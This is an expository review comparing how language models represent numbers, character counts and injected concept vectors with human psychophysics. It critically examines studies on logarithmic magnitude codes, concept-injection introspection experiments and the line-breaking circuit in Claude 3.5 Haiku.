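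All four accounts can be true at once, because a vector with thousands of entries can contain a logarithmic direction and several circles. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) gives a small example. In the model Qwen2.5-Math, the direction that separates odd from even numbers was nearly perpendicular (88.8°) to the direction of magnitude, so a number's representation could change along one without changing much along the other. Hu, Niu and Varma also looked for the size effect, which a logarithmic scale predicts and which in people means that 1 and 2 are easier to tell apart than 8 and 9. The activations of BERT, an older model, showed the effect in every task they tested, while those of Qwen2.5-Math showed it only in some.

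The mixture also affects how models compare numbers. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025), six models rated the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance (the number of characters one must change to turn one number into the other) explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. The share for edit distance was 31% when the prompt marked the numbers as text strings and 16% when it marked them as integers. A model can therefore have a logarithmic component and still not follow Weber's law in a task that draws mainly on the digits.

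### From frequency to a logarithm

The usual explanation for a logarithmic code comes from neuroscience. According to the theory of efficient coding, a brain with limited resources should represent common values more precisely than rare ones. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, derived how much more precisely. They considered N noisy neurons with a fixed total firing rate R, each of which responds most strongly to its own preferred value of the stimulus s. If p(s) is the frequency of s in the environment and d(s) is the number of neurons per unit of s, the arrangement that transmits the most information is

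d(s) = N · p(s)

The smallest difference that an observer could detect from these neurons' responses is then

δ(s) ∝ 1 / (N · √R · p(s))

The threshold is thus inversely proportional to the frequency. If the frequency of a value s falls as 1/s, the threshold grows in proportion to s, which is Weber's law. A value's position on the internal scale is the number of neurons that prefer smaller values, and summing 1/s makes this scale logarithmic. For values from 1 to 1,000, a third of the neurons would cover 1 to 10, another third 10 to 100 and the rest 100 to 1,000. The neurons' tuning curves also widen as values become rarer. Tuning curves for character counts in one Claude model widen in a similar way as the count grows.

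If the frequency instead falls as s^(−α), with α below 1, the same sum gives a power law with the Stevens exponent

n = 1 − α

and thresholds grow as s^α.

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, compared the theory with data on five sensory attributes, including the pitch of sounds and the orientation of edges. For four of them they estimated p(s) from recordings or photographs, and the predicted thresholds came close to those measured in people. (For speed, they had to work backwards from the thresholds to the frequencies.)

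The result depends on what the system optimises. If the neurons minimise the average squared threshold instead of maximising information, δ grows only as p^(−1/4). With frequencies of 1/s, thresholds would then grow as the fourth root of s, far more slowly than under Weber's law. A transformer also has no firing-rate budget, and its training minimises errors in predicting text. The derivation therefore does not guarantee that training will produce the same code, and Cacioli presented the study as a test of whether the statistics of text are enough to produce it.

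### Distances between activations

Cacioli registered the hypotheses in advance and tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using the base version of Llama as a comparison and adding Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct after registration. The study used four methods: distances between activations, comparison judgments, a measure of how finely the activations separate neighbouring values, and activation patching. The stimuli were 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Each appeared in five sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity".

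For each layer, Cacioli averaged the activations over the five sentences and computed the distance between every pair of stimuli (325 pairs for the numbers). Cacioli then correlated the ranks of these distances with those predicted by a linear scale, |m − n|, and by a logarithmic one, |ln m − ln n|. For numbers in Llama, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic prediction and 0.51 to 0.69 with the linear one. The logarithmic prediction had the higher correlation at all 16 of the later layers, for all three kinds of quantity and in both main models. It also had the higher correlation at most layers in Qwen, though the correlations were weaker, reaching at most 0.79.

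Fitting a power law gave a Stevens exponent of about 0.01 for numbers in all three models, which makes the scale practically logarithmic. This is much stronger compression than for brightness in people (0.33), or even for the most compressed ratings of gains and losses that Marks and Vollberg obtained from models (about 0.16). Such close agreement between three models is a little suspicious, and might mean that 0.01 was the lowest value the fitting procedure could return.

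The evidence against a linear scale is good, at least for numbers. The length of the numbers does not explain the result, since Llama received almost every number as a single token. Logarithmic magnitude alone also accounted for 55 to 63% of the variance in the distances, compared with 8 to 15% for the number of digits.

However, the choice of numbers limits what else the distances can show. Of the 17 values from 10 upwards, 16 end in zero, so they share the same point on Levy and Geva's circle for the units digit. A strong code for that digit would hardly affect these distances. Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if the linear, logarithmic and power-law scales fitted badly. They fitted well, so Cacioli did not run the search, and the study is not evidence against the waves that Kadlčík and colleagues found.

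The results for durations are harder to interpret. Over a range from one second to a year, a linear scale would put seconds, minutes and hours at nearly the same point, so a better fit than the linear scale is only weak evidence for a logarithmic one. The stimuli also used natural units, with short durations in seconds and long ones in days. Durations of similar length therefore tend to share a unit word, and activations that reflected only the words would already look partly logarithmic. This is a real possibility, because Cacioli found that activations for equal quantities in different units were less alike than those for different quantities in the same unit.

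Cacioli measured fineness as the inverse of the distance between neighbouring stimuli, and expected it to fall as numbers grow. It did in Llama, at 31 of 33 layers, but not in Mistral or Qwen. Those two failures are weak evidence against a logarithmic scale, because the stimuli were unevenly spaced. From 1 to 9, the ratio between neighbours shrinks from 2 to 1.125, so a logarithmic scale places them closer together as the numbers grow, and the measure should rise. After Cacioli corrected for the spacing, the measure was nearly constant, as a logarithmic scale predicts, though this analysis was not preregistered.

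### Do the statistics of text explain the code?

Cacioli counted six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that their frequency falls as s^(−0.77). He considers this close enough to 1/s because, he argues, the theory predicts roughly logarithmic compression whenever frequency falls as s^(−α) with an exponent α between 0.5 and 1.5. The derivation above doesn't support that, since it gives a square-root scale at α = 0.5 and a Stevens exponent of 0.23 at α = 0.77.

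The gap between exponents of 0.23 and 0.01 is large in practice. With an exponent of 0.23, the range from 1 to 10 takes up 18% of the internal scale, 10 to 100 takes up 30%, and 100 to 1,000 takes up 52%. With an exponent of 0.01, each takes up about a third. Between 1 and 1,000, the Weber fraction would shrink to about a fifth of its value with an exponent of 0.23 but stay nearly constant with 0.01. Cacioli suggests that models compress more because they lack biological limits and because numbers share the activations with everything else a model represents. That may be right, but the simple theory includes neither effect, so the measured exponent does not confirm the theory.

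Testing whether number frequencies cause the spacing would require changing them in the training data and seeing whether the spacing changes too. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes similar experiments on the waves rather than the logarithmic spacing. In one version of the training text, the numbers kept their overall frequencies but lost all information about which of them occur together. The waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 still appeared. Another version broke the link between numbers and their contexts by giving each text the numbers from a different text. A probe's score for reading the last digit (Cohen's κ, in percent) then fell from 85.4 to 28.8. Frequencies can therefore be enough to create a pattern, but an easily readable code depends on the words around the numbers.

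Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, attribute similar patterns to how often words occur together, rather than to efficient coding, in which common values get more of a model's limited precision. They observe that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. From this symmetry they prove that word-embedding models place the months on a circle and historical years on a smooth curve, and these predictions match the geometry found in large language models.

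Years are a useful case because the most familiar ones are not the smallest. In *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), 12 models rated the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. Ordinary logarithmic distance best predicted most models' ratings when the prompt called the items numbers, but logarithmic distance from 2025 did when it called them years, so that 2020 and 2021 seemed less alike than 1620 and 1621. Li and colleagues describe this as a subjective reference point in the present. They set the point at 2025 instead of fitting it to the data, and a separate estimate put it between 2010 and 2024 in the five models where it was clear.

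The training text could explain this even if the model has no sense of the present. Recent years probably appear most often in that text, so an efficient code would separate them most finely. The text also contains few events that could distinguish 2350 from 2351. Li and colleagues found that three embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search and comparison, bunch distant years together in the same way. They conclude that the structure of the training text contributes to the effect.

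### Do the judgments follow?

Even a perfectly logarithmic scale produces Weber's law only if the noise along it is constant. When people estimate how many objects they see, the spread of their estimates grows in proportion to the number, a pattern called scalar variability. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), a registered follow-up to Cacioli's study, reports that transformers' magnitude representations lack this pattern. If so, their thresholds need not follow Weber's law, even though the spacing is logarithmic.

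Cacioli measured the judgments directly, mainly by asking models which of two expressions stood for the larger quantity. The expressions used mixed wordings, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", so that the models could not just compare digits. The 1,500 pairs had ratios from 1.05 to 3. Llama chose correctly for 78.5% of the pairs, Mistral for 74.8% and Qwen for 83.9%. In Llama and Qwen, the ratio of the two quantities predicted accuracy better than their difference did, as Weber's law requires. In Mistral, the difference predicted accuracy better.

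The Weber fractions were 0.20 for Llama, 0.53 for Mistral and 0.18 for Qwen. Cacioli points out that the values for Llama and Qwen fall in the human range for numerical magnitude, 0.10 to 0.25. But the 95% intervals, 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen, are too wide to show that the true values fall in that range.

Llama's accuracy is a further reason for doubt, because it varied less with the ratio than a Weber fraction of 0.20 predicts. An observer with that Weber fraction and an ordinary S-shaped curve would be right about 57% of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and nearly always at a ratio of 3. At those ratios, Llama was right 75.2% and 89.2% of the time. By the usual 75% rule, its Weber fraction would be about 0.05. The figure of 0.20 includes a correction for Llama's preference for one of the two answer positions. Llama's flatter curve suggests that many of its errors had little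 to do with how close the quantities were. For example, a model that misreads an expression like "three dozen" will make mistakes at any ratio.

When both quantities were in digits, Llama and Qwen reached 99.9% accuracy, which is too high to show an effect of ratio. Levy and Geva had given Llama 3 8B a harder version, with pairs of numbers that differed in only one digit. Weber's law predicts far more errors for 121 and 122 than for 121 and 221. The model was right for 94% of the pairs that differed in the units, 97% of those that differed in the tens and 92% of those that differed in the hundreds. These comparisons with digits therefore do not follow Weber's law, which would be expected if they rely on the codes for individual digits.

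Mistral's result with digits is unclear because Cacioli reports conflicting accuracies. A table gives 50.0%, with the model favouring one answer position, and Cacioli concludes that Mistral lacks a working link between its magnitude code and its answers. Elsewhere, Cacioli attributes a failed patching experiment to both main models being near ceiling on digit comparisons, at 97.6% and 99.4%. The prompts may have differed, but either way, a model without such a link could hardly have scored 74.8% on the mixed wordings, or 86.3% on a task that put the quantities in a short, story-like context.

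The base version of Llama had activations at least as logarithmic as those of the instruction-tuned version, but it scored 50% on the main task. Cacioli similarly infers that pretraining creates the geometry and instruction tuning creates the ability to use it. But the base model could not follow the instruction, so the task did not measure whether it can compare numbers. Levy and Geva got their high accuracies with sentences that the model only had to complete.

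On durations and distances, both main models scored at chance (47% to 50%), although their activations for these quantities were also logarithmic. Cacioli calls this the study's most informative dissociation. But the questions mixed units, such as comparing one year with 200 days, so a model that could not convert units would fail however well it represented magnitude. The registered plan required a repeat with a single unit if activations depended on the unit. They did, but Cacioli did not run the repeat. He argues that it would not have changed the overall verdict on the hypothesis, but acknowledges that omitting it weakens the claim. Until someone runs it, a failure to convert units explains the results at least as well as the idea that the models encode magnitude but don't use it.

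Testing models with images would avoid both digits and units. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) is a benchmark for vision-language models that uses pictures of three categories of object, at 12 numerosity levels and under six controlled conditions. It is designed to probe every stage from the vision encoder to the language model to find where information about the number of objects is lost. People recognise up to four objects at a glance, almost without error, and estimate larger numbers. A model that did the same should follow Weber's law only for more than four objects.

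### Which activations affect the answer?

When Cacioli shifted Llama's activations at layer 5 along the probe's magnitude direction, the probability of the answer changed by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as when the shifts were in random directions. Larger shifts had larger effects. At layer 23, where the distances were most nearly logarithmic, the effect was only about 1.2 times that of random directions. Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones the model uses to compare quantities.

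The paper gives the effect at layer 23 as 0.1 percentage points in a table but 1.1 points in the discussion, where the random directions have an effect of 0.9 points. Only the larger figure clearly matches the reported ratio of 1.2 (1.1 divided by 0.9). If it is correct, shifts at layer 23 moved the answers about 40% as much as shifts at layer 5, but shifts in random directions had nearly the same effect. In Mistral, the ratio differed little between the early layer (2.9) and the late one (2.3).

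Cacioli also may not have shifted the activations in the right direction. The probe's perfect fit is not enough to identify that direction, because countless others would have fitted the 26 numbers just as well. Cacioli checked that the main axis of variation in the activations correlated with the logarithm of the number (above 0.80). This makes the chosen direction plausible, but a different one might have had a larger effect at layer 23.

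A simpler explanation for the late layers comes from Zhu and colleagues, who patched activations in Mistral-7B while it added two numbers. Before layer 14, changing the activations at the number's own tokens strongly affected the sum. After layer 20 it had almost no effect, and only the last token of the prompt mattered, apparently because the needed information had already been passed on. Cacioli's direction came from activations at the number's tokens, so it may have described activations that the model no longer used by layer 23. Cacioli cites Zhu and colleagues as having found that late layers retain numbers without using them, but their remark was about token positions, not layers.

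The experiments of Zhu and colleagues also show that models use more than one of the codes. In the sum 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activations at the digit 5 with those from a run on 9999. The model answered 10912, which is 9678 + 1234, so the patch had changed only that digit. But when they pushed the activations at layers 14 to 19 along the probe's direction for the logarithm of the answer, the model gave a larger number in 73% of cases. Levy and Geva also edited single digits. Turning the circle for the 7 in 375 halfway round, for example, should give 325. These edits produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A shift along a linear magnitude direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The logarithmic component can make an answer larger or smaller, but the exact number depends mostly on the digits.

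## Can a model detect a signal placed directly in its activations?

Researchers can shift a model's activations along a magnitude direction to test whether its answer to an ordinary question changes. They can also treat the added vector as the stimulus and ask the model whether it detects anything. This second experiment has no simple human counterpart, because the stimulus bypasses the text, which is the model's equivalent of sensory input. The prompt is the same whether or not a vector has been added.

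### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, calls this method concept injection. To make a vector for "dust", Lindsey gave a Claude model the request "Tell me about dust" and recorded the activations h at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Subtracting the average for 100 other words removes what all such requests have in common:

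v = h(dust) − average h(other words)

During the test, a program adds the vector to the activations at the same layer, with strength α:

h′ = h + α · v

In the prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. The injection started just before this question and continued through the reply. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought, name the right concept, and report the thought before mentioning the concept.

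Some later studies first scale the vector to a length of one, or to the typical length of the activations. A strength of 4 can therefore be a much larger change in one study than in another, so their thresholds are not comparable.

### Too weak and too strong

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at its best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Injection strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. With weaker injections, the model usually reported nothing. With stronger ones, the concept dominated the reply. For example, after an injection of "vegetables", the model said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Very strong injections often produced garbled text. Success therefore rises and then falls with injection strength, because strong injections disrupt the model's ability to report them. A staircase procedure could easily go wrong here, since it assumes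 that stronger stimuli are easier to detect.

When a concept was injected in later layers, the model sometimes denied an injection, then mentioned the concept by accident and corrected itself. Lindsey did not count these replies as successes because the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. The model reported no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it reported only 9 of 100.

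None of the standard Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A 20% hit rate with no false alarms in 100 trials gives a d' and a criterion of about 1.7 each, after the usual correction for a rate of zero. An unbiased observer with that sensitivity would be right about 81% of the time, so the low success rate may reflect a strict criterion more than poor sensitivity. The estimate is rough, because a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials, and its d' would be only about 1.0.

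The question also affects the criterion. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies from trials with an injection suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

### When "yes" is not detection

These estimates of sensitivity assume that the injection does not change the criterion, but adding a vector can change how readily a model gives a particular answer. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), for example, reports that an emotional vector shifted the criterion of a vision-language model that assesses damaged buildings. If a concept vector makes "yes" more likely in answer to any question, the model will say "yes" on injected trials and "no" on the others without detecting anything. The ordinary false-alarm rate cannot reveal this bias because it is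 measured on trials without the vector. To measure the bias, researchers have to inject the vector and ask a question whose correct answer is "no".

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B. The model detected injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy, by a measure that corrects for its usual preference for "no". The injection raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 when the model was asked about the injection, and by 3.22 when it was asked a factual question, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost equal in size and had a correlation of 0.999, so the whole effect was a criterion shift.

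*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) describes what appears to be the same result but concludes that the model's "yes" answers reflect genuine detection. The earlier conclusion is right, since equal shifts on both questions can be explained without detection.

Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. But this control can miss a large bias toward "yes" if the questions have obvious answers. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Latent Introspection*. They injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during an earlier turn of the conversation and removed the vector before asking about the injection, so the model could use only the traces left in its stored activations. The probability of "yes" rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how such traces persist, it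 rose from 0.8% to 39.9%.

That second increase multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 80. If a factual question starts with a "yes" probability of 0.001%, the same bias would raise it to only 0.08%, which would look like no effect. Questions without a clear answer are a better control, because the bias would raise a "yes" probability of 50% to nearly 99%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts of at most 8 percentage points on such questions, so a uniform bias cannot explain their result. A bias that depends on the question might still explain part of it, because questions that invite mistakes, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points.

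In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used control questions that closely resembled the real one. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B at many layers and strengths. At many of the layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. This suggests a bias specific to the experiment's wording, which control questions about ordinary facts would not reveal.

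At other layers, the question about the model itself had a clear advantage. With injections at layer 30, Qwen reported detection in 53.9% of coherent replies, averaged over strengths. At the highest strength at that layer, it also said it felt as though it had hands 29% of the time, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. Both rates were below the detection rate, so after allowing for bias, Qwen probably did detect some injections, but far fewer than the raw rate suggests.

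Another check is to reverse the vector. If a vector works by pushing activations towards "yes", its opposite should push them towards "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Gemma 3 27B by injecting the difference between two concept vectors in both directions. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection in both directions, which a bias along a single direction cannot explain.

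### Naming the concept and reporting it early

A model could name an injected concept without detecting it, because the injection makes the model more likely to talk about that concept. A bias towards "yes" would not supply the right word by itself, but the model could answer "yes" because of that bias, start to describe the thought, and then produce the right word because the vector makes it more likely.

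Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that Qwen can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of which concept had been injected. Stopping the injection before the reply hardly changed how often Qwen reported one, but at later layers it sharply reduced how often the concept appeared in the reply. The correct word appeared after an average of 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses.

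Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether a model could identify an injected concept by having it pick from a list of nine after the injection had ended. Using the best prompt and reading the answer from a layer just before the output, they recovered 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. The model identified "programming" in 99.9% of the trials where it was injected, but never identified "cats" or "bread". This shows that some information about the concept remains in the activations, though it could still affect the answer by making the concept's word more likely.

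Lindsey requires the model to report the signal before it mentions the concept, so the model can't be inferring the signal from its own text. But a bias towards "yes" can still affect the first word of the reply, so early reports also need the control questions.

### Where is it, and which is stronger?

A forced-choice task doesn't involve answering "yes", so a bias toward that answer can't affect the result. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten sentences, injected a vector into the tokens of one and asked which it was. Llama chose the correct sentence up to 88% of the time, although the same model had shown no detection beyond what bias could explain in the yes/no task. This worked only when the vector was injected in early layers, probably because the model needs the later layers to carry the information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer.

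They also injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths to cancel any preference for one position. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring a just-noticeable difference. At layer 3, Llama was right 83% of the time for strengths 3 and 7, and 73% for strengths 2 and 6. Weber's law predicts the opposite order, since 6 is three times 2 but 7 is only 2.3 times 3. Two pairs at one layer are too few to establish a different law, and the weakest injections may have been too faint to compare. Nobody has measured the full curve that would settle this.

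Models can still have a strong bias when "none" is one of the options. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a vector at one of ten positions or nowhere, and asked three models for the position or "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the models located 44% to 66% of the injections. When there was no injection, Llama 3.1 8B still reported one on 30% of trials if the digits labelling the positions were in order, and on 87% if the digits were shuffled.

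### The detection curve and its mechanism

The clearest detection curve comes from models trained for the task. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report concepts injected into their activations, then tested them on new concepts. Gemma 2 9B detected almost no injections below strength 1 but more than 90% at strength 2, and no model reported an injection when there was none.

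Rivera and Africa derive such a steep rise from signal detection theory. Activations vary from prompt to prompt, and a matrix Σ describes how much they vary in each direction and how these variations go together. For the best possible linear detector, the ratio of signal to noise is

d' = α · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Sensitivity therefore grows in proportion to strength, and a vector is easier to detect along directions in which the activations rarely vary. If the detector answers "yes" only when the evidence is more than three standard deviations above its average without an injection, it will detect 7% of injections at a d' of 1.5, 50% at 3 and 93% at 4.5. The detection curve can therefore be steep without a special mechanism that switches on at the threshold.

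The trained models did not detect every disturbance. Gemma rejected 94% of random vectors of the same length, but it had been trained to reject such vectors. It also missed nearly all concept vectors computed by methods that produced very different directions from those of the training vectors. Its curve therefore describes how well it learned to detect one family of vectors.

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in a Gemma model without this special training. They found features (patterns of activity inside the network) that promote the answer "no" when there is no injection. They call these features gates. An injection activates many other features that suppress the gates, and stronger injections suppress them more, whether the vector is added or subtracted. When the researchers restored the strongest gates to their activity on trials without an injection, the detection rate fell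 from 39.5% to 10.1%.

This mechanism is much weaker in the base model, which answered "yes" about as often without an injection (42.3%) as with one (39.5% to 41.7% at strengths up to 4). In another model, OLMo, useful detection first appeared after the training stage that used pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Macar and colleagues also removed a direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations. At strength 2, the hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. They take this as evidence of a hidden ability, but a criterion shift alone could explain it. Sensitivity (d') was about 1.8 after the removal, and it would have been the same before if the true false-alarm rate was about 1 in 900, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

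Zou and colleagues found that one group of attention heads affects whether a model reports an injection, and another affects which position it reports. Restoring 32 "gate heads" to their clean outputs made the model answer "none" more often, even when other heads still supplied the position. Redirecting the attention of one or two "router heads" in a later layer often changed the reported position. Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing attention layers had little effect. Differences between the tasks probably explain the different results, since only attention can carry information from an injected position to the end of the prompt.

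### Detection and self-monitoring

A successful detection curve shows that a disturbance inside the model can affect its report in a graded way, but not that the model represents the disturbance as a fact about itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain length. Such a rule would reliably detect strong injections without monitoring anything else.

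Singh and colleagues tested whether models distinguish injections from other unusual situations. In one condition, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but injected nothing. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called this an injected thought, and they still failed to distinguish the prompt from an injection when "textual manipulation" was one of the options. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

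However, Lederman and Mahowald found no false alarms without an injection when they made the model's earlier reply a single out-of-place word, such as "Bread". An instruction to be obsessed is a much stronger manipulation than one odd word, so the two results are compatible, but they don't establish how specific the detector is.

Locating an injection may require even less access to the model's own processing. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors four times as long as typical activations into one of nine sentences at the first layer of OLMo 3 32B. Early in training, a probe at a later layer identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. The probe scored 37.2% even on the untrained model, whose weights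 were random. The architecture alone therefore carries some information about the location to the end of the prompt, and the model mainly has to learn to use it in its answer.

Being able to detect injected vectors also did not help Rivera and Africa's models resist them. When the researchers used vectors to push Gemma towards wrong answers to factual questions, they succeeded 14.1% of the time with the original model and 39.6% of the time with the one trained to detect injections. Some of this increase may be a side effect of fine-tuning.

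## Can knowledge of a model's circuit be used to build an illusion for it?

Injecting a vector changes a model's activations without changing its text. Researchers can also find out how a model computes some quantity, then use that knowledge to write a text that makes the computation go wrong. At Anthropic, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They had a detailed account of the mechanism before they looked for an illusion, whereas psychologists still disagree about what causes the Müller-Lyer illusion.

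### Breaking lines without seeing them

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict the next token in such a text, a model has to detect when a line is full. A person can see this at a glance, but a model receives only a sequence of tokens, with no character counts.

The main example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but with the space before it the line would reach 51 characters, so the correct next token is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

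Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

The researchers first tried to find the mechanism using only probes and patching, but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. They then used a dictionary of 10 million features that a separate network had learned to extract from Haiku's activations. An attribution graph for the aluminum prompt showed which features excited or inhibited others, and pointed to separate features for the current position in the line, the width of the previous line and the distance to the limit.

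### From token lengths to a character count

The vector that Haiku assigns to a token before the first layer contains information about the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers use these lengths to estimate the number of characters since the last newline. They multiply the number of tokens by an average length and then correct the result.

For the first s tokens of a line, a counting head attends to the preceding newline. Its output then represents about 4s characters, because tokens average about four characters. Later in the line, the head spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, up to r of them. Once the newline receives no attention, the line must contain at least s + r tokens, and the output represents about 4(s + r) characters. The head raises the estimate if the tokens within range are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter.

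Each head has its own s and r, so each gives information about a different stretch of the line. The summed output of five heads in the first layer explained 93% of the variance in the true count. With the second layer, whose heads also use the first layer's estimate, eleven heads explained 97%.

Ten features represent the resulting count, each active over a limited range. Around the word "called", for example, the active features cover roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the code is coarser for large counts, like a logarithmic code for number.

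These features are samples from a continuous curve. For each count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after the early layers. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages, and in the first three directions the averages formed something like a helix. A linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), which fits a helix as well as a straight line, because a helix also advances steadily along its axis.

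The count is approximate at this stage. Probes trained to pick one of the 150 values were typically off by about 5 characters, although the estimate becomes more precise in later layers.

### Why use a curve instead of a line?

An attention head weights an earlier token according to a score, the dot product of a vector from the current token and a vector from the earlier one. For the head to detect that a line is nearly full, this score must peak when the current count i is slightly below the line width k. If the model stored each quantity along a single direction, the score would be proportional to i · k, which grows with both numbers and so has no peak near the end of the line.

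On a circle, the head can do better. Suppose that the model stores the count as (cos ωi, sin ωi) and the width as (cos ωk, sin ωk). The head can rotate the count by a fixed angle ωε before multiplying, which gives

score = cos(ω(k − i − ε))

This is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. A rotation needs at least two dimensions, so it is impossible along a straight line.

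However, one circle gives a very broad peak. If a full turn covers 150 characters, the score is still 0.81 when the count is 15 characters from the best match. Averaging the scores from three circles, with turns of 150, 75 and 50 characters, reduces this to 0.27. Three circles take up six dimensions, the same number Gurnee and colleagues used to describe Haiku's curve. Waves of this kind capture nearly as much of the curve's variation as the best six directions do, though the curve is not exactly a sum of such circles.

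The average of the three scores also drops below zero, to −0.44, at a distance of 30 characters. Haiku's activations show a similar pattern. The vectors for neighbouring counts are alike, those for counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts still further apart are more similar again. Gurnee and colleagues show that this pattern, which they call ringing, results from fitting a sharply curved line into few dimensions.

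A curve also separates the counts better than a ray does. With equal steps along a ray, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, but a transformer repeatedly rescales its vectors to a standard length, which would remove most of that difference. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would also separate them, but would take 150 dimensions.

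### Comparing the count with the width

At each newline, Haiku has another set of features for the width of the line that just ended. What Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current count. In the ordinary activations, the directions for a count and for the matching width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. They found that a boundary head's weights align the two sets of directions almost perfectly (cosine about 1), but with a small offset, so that each count matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the current line is almost full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

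A single boundary head would respond similarly with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Haiku uses several such heads, usually in sets of about three, whose responses peak at different distances from the end of the line. Their summed output distinguishes all the distances that matter. It is not known how Haiku determines a single width when the earlier lines differ in length. It might use the longest line, for instance, or an average of recent ones.

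In late layers, Haiku combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the word it is about to produce. It represents the two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. On real text, such a boundary predicted whether a newline came next with an AUC of 0.91. Part of the error arises because Haiku sometimes mispredicts the next word.

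On the aluminum prompt, the feature that most influences the answer activates when the next word would overrun the line. It makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two strongest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and one for the approaching end of the line.

### Do these activations control the line break?

Gurnee and colleagues first removed the count's directions from the activations at one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Haiku therefore needs the count's directions to predict line breaks and seems to need them for little else.

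The second test changed the count instead of removing it. At the end of the aluminum prompt, where the true count is 42, the researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for some other count c:

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The researchers substituted a different character count at three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, keeping the two counts consistent. The text stayed the same, but the probability of a newline changed with the substituted count, even when the researchers altered only the six dimensions of the curve. Substituting different values for the number of characters remaining also changed the prediction.

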